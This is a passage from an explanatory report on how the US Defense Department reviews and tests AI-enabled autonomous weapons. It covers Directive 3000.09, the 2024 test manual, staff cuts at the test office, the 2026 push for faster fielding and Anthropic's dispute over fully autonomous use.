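Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Sending an approved weapon to a different war might therefore require new approval, but the directive doesn't define "substantially".

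Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. The table applies the directive's text to systems like those in earlier sections.

| Type of system | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes |
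| Drone that homes in on a target its pilot chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised air defence with an automatic mode, like Patriot | Yes | Probably not |
| Targeting software, like the Maven Smart System | Probably not | No |
| Radar warning receiver | Probably not | No |

The exemption for air defence is understandable, since these weapons often have to react within seconds. But it would probably cover a new system like Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The three senior officials would then not have to approve the system, though it would still have to go through the tests, and the Pentagon's operational test office would judge the results if it oversaw the programme.

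The directive does not cover targeting software, even when it helps staff choose 1,000 targets in a day, because the software is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring Maven's recognition models under the directive's testing rules. The tests would also need to cover the databases, because testing the models alone would not have corrected the outdated record behind the Minab school strike.

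A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones, and only policy keeps them in that category. Letting such a weapon select its own targets would require senior approval but might require no new code. If testers had tried it only on targets that operators chose, they would know little about how well it selects targets on its own.

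Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work. No weapon was known to have gone through one, according to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). The Pentagon was still not discussing individual reviews later in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

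### Unfamiliar data in the 2024 manual

Operational testing checks whether a complete system works for its users under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out how to do this for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the department does not appear to have amended it since.

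Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and test it on a third, which they share with the official testers. The testers then use a fourth, independent set that they keep from the developers. This set must have "no common instance" with the others and must include "out-of-distribution samples", to show how well the system works in "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". If testers had used images of snow to test Maven's models in this way, they might have found the models' weakness before the war in Ukraine.

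The rule still allows an easy test, because a near-copy of a training image meets the "no common instance" requirement unless testers keep whole vehicle types or places out of the training data. The manual also tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, which cover only events that planners have thought of.

The independent set may consist of synthetic data too. This is sometimes unavoidable, but a system could then perform better in an official test than against real equipment, as the French team's radar classifiers did.

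Testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including the people who use it. The manual lists tests of the model by itself, including under enemy attack, among the things that testing "may include". It expects the independent data set to grow over time, so testers can add each new disguise or weapon after someone has recorded it.

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, although Directive 3000.09 still requires testing of any weapon that uses them. The department plans to add both to the manual when test procedures mature. The AI agents that fought a human-piloted F-16 in 2023 came from research based on reinforcement learning, and the language model in the Maven Smart System is generative AI.

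### What Pentagon testers cannot yet do

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. The main guide to this testing for AI is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Manuals set out what the department requires and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September.

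The AI guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Small changes in the input can change a model's answer, its answers depend on the training data in complex ways, and developers keep altering the system. As a result, testers struggle to generalize from one test to other conditions.

The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and making more use of formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a stated property. For example, an engineer could prove that a drone's control software will never order it to leave a set area, as long as its position data is correct. Proving that an image model will recognise every tank is much harder, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of what every tank will look like.

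The guidebook does not focus on software that follows human-written rules, because ordinary software testing already covers it. Patriot's history partly supports this view. Operational tests revealed the system's misclassifications before the Iraq war, but the Army did not pass the results on to Patriot crews.

Outside reviewers have also found that the department's methods fall short. In 2023, before the manual and the guidebook came out, the National Academies told the Air Force that AI models could not robustly detect conditions they had not been trained on. In a June 2025 report for CSIS, Carol Kuntz found that the department lacked tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms. CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of a model may not match its performance in operations. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's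 own test office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Defense Department uses, according to LawAI. A common framework would make results easier to compare, but testers would still lack images of weapons that an enemy has hidden.

### Cuts at the operational test office

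The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the 2024 manual, approves test plans for major programmes and sets standards for monitoring weapons after they enter service. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued in a memo that some of the office's work was redundant and not required by law. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

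Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. The effect on AI testing is hard to measure from outside. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller central office won't necessarily reduce the number of trials, but it leaves fewer independent experts to notice when a service has set itself an easy test, or to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI.

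### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

Directive 3000.09 also requires lawyers to review whether each weapon is consistent with the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, similarly requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

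To judge whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough, these lawyers need testers to measure how often it makes mistakes in the places where commanders will use it. If nobody has tested it there, the lawyers have to review it without knowing that error rate. The directive also requires legal reviews of modifications, but it does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a modification.

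Britain's main rules on military AI, published in 2024 as JSP 936, apply throughout defence, including to software that is not part of a weapon, so they would cover a British version of Maven. This broader scope seems sensible, since targeting software can contribute to a fatal mistake even if it doesn't fire a weapon. But British testers have the same difficulty getting data on hidden enemy weapons.

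### The 2026 push for speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, which call for testing and assurance within a system's defined uses. But the definition doesn't specify the level of performance, so it will have little practical effect until someone decides which unintended conditions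 to test and what score is good enough. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard test methods that could settle this, though the memorandum allows them to keep the methods classified.

Senator Ruben Gallego was worried that the revision would be rushed. In a June letter, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it sped up fielding or shortened testing. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that staff were already hurrying to meet the deadline.

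A Senate panel approved provisions on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Human authority might prevent some errors, but it would not make a model more accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

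The Pentagon's other measures this autumn have mostly aimed at speed. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo was meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons against drones (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

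Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. One reason was that the acquisition system was not keeping up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for creating robotics careers, discussing new legal powers with Congress and nominating a commander. None of these deadlines concerns testing, though the command would still have to follow the directive.

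### Anthropic's claim about reliability

In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. In February, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon rejected this limit on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). In June, a Pentagon official responded to wider concerns by saying that a human is always in the loop and responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

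This answer covers who is responsible for a mistake, but not how often the models make one. Anthropic objected to weapons without a human in the loop, so keeping a human there would largely meet its objection. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every attack. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows autonomous weapons that pass the necessary reviews.

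Neither side appears to have published failure rates for a language model that selects targets. The 2024 manual cannot be used to settle the dispute, because it excludes generative AI.

### Fielding early or testing first

The argument for fielding early is strongest when the enemy changes quickly. If drone designs change every six weeks, a weapon that spends three months in testing may be out of date when it reaches the front. Data on the real enemy comes only from use in war, and soldiers have to make do with older equipment while a new weapon is tested.

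Suppose an enemy sends 100 drones a month. The current defence stops 50, and a new one should stop 70 but might have a flaw that reduces this to 30. Three months of testing would reveal the flaw. If the new defence works, waiting lets 60 more drones through. If it is flawed, using it immediately lets 20 more through each month until crews notice and switch back. If they notice within a month, immediate use stops more drones on average than waiting if the chance of a flaw is below 75%. If they take three months, the chance must be below 50%.

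These invented figures include only missed drones. If the flaw makes the system fire on friendly aircraft, the harm is much greater, and a software update can't undo the deaths. Users may take much longer to learn that a missile hit the wrong building than that a drone missed a truck. Early fielding also gives the enemy more time to study the system and find its weaknesses.

Learning from a system's use in the field also depends on people sharing what they find. Ukraine's drone crews share their findings with manufacturers, but in 2003 Patriot units did not tell each other what they had learned.

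It therefore makes sense to field a system early if its failures would do little harm and be easy to see, and to test more thoroughly first if it could kill the wrong people. The directive already links the standard of testing to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Counter-drone weapons are a hard case because they need frequent updates, but an interceptor that mistakes a light aircraft for a drone could kill everyone aboard.
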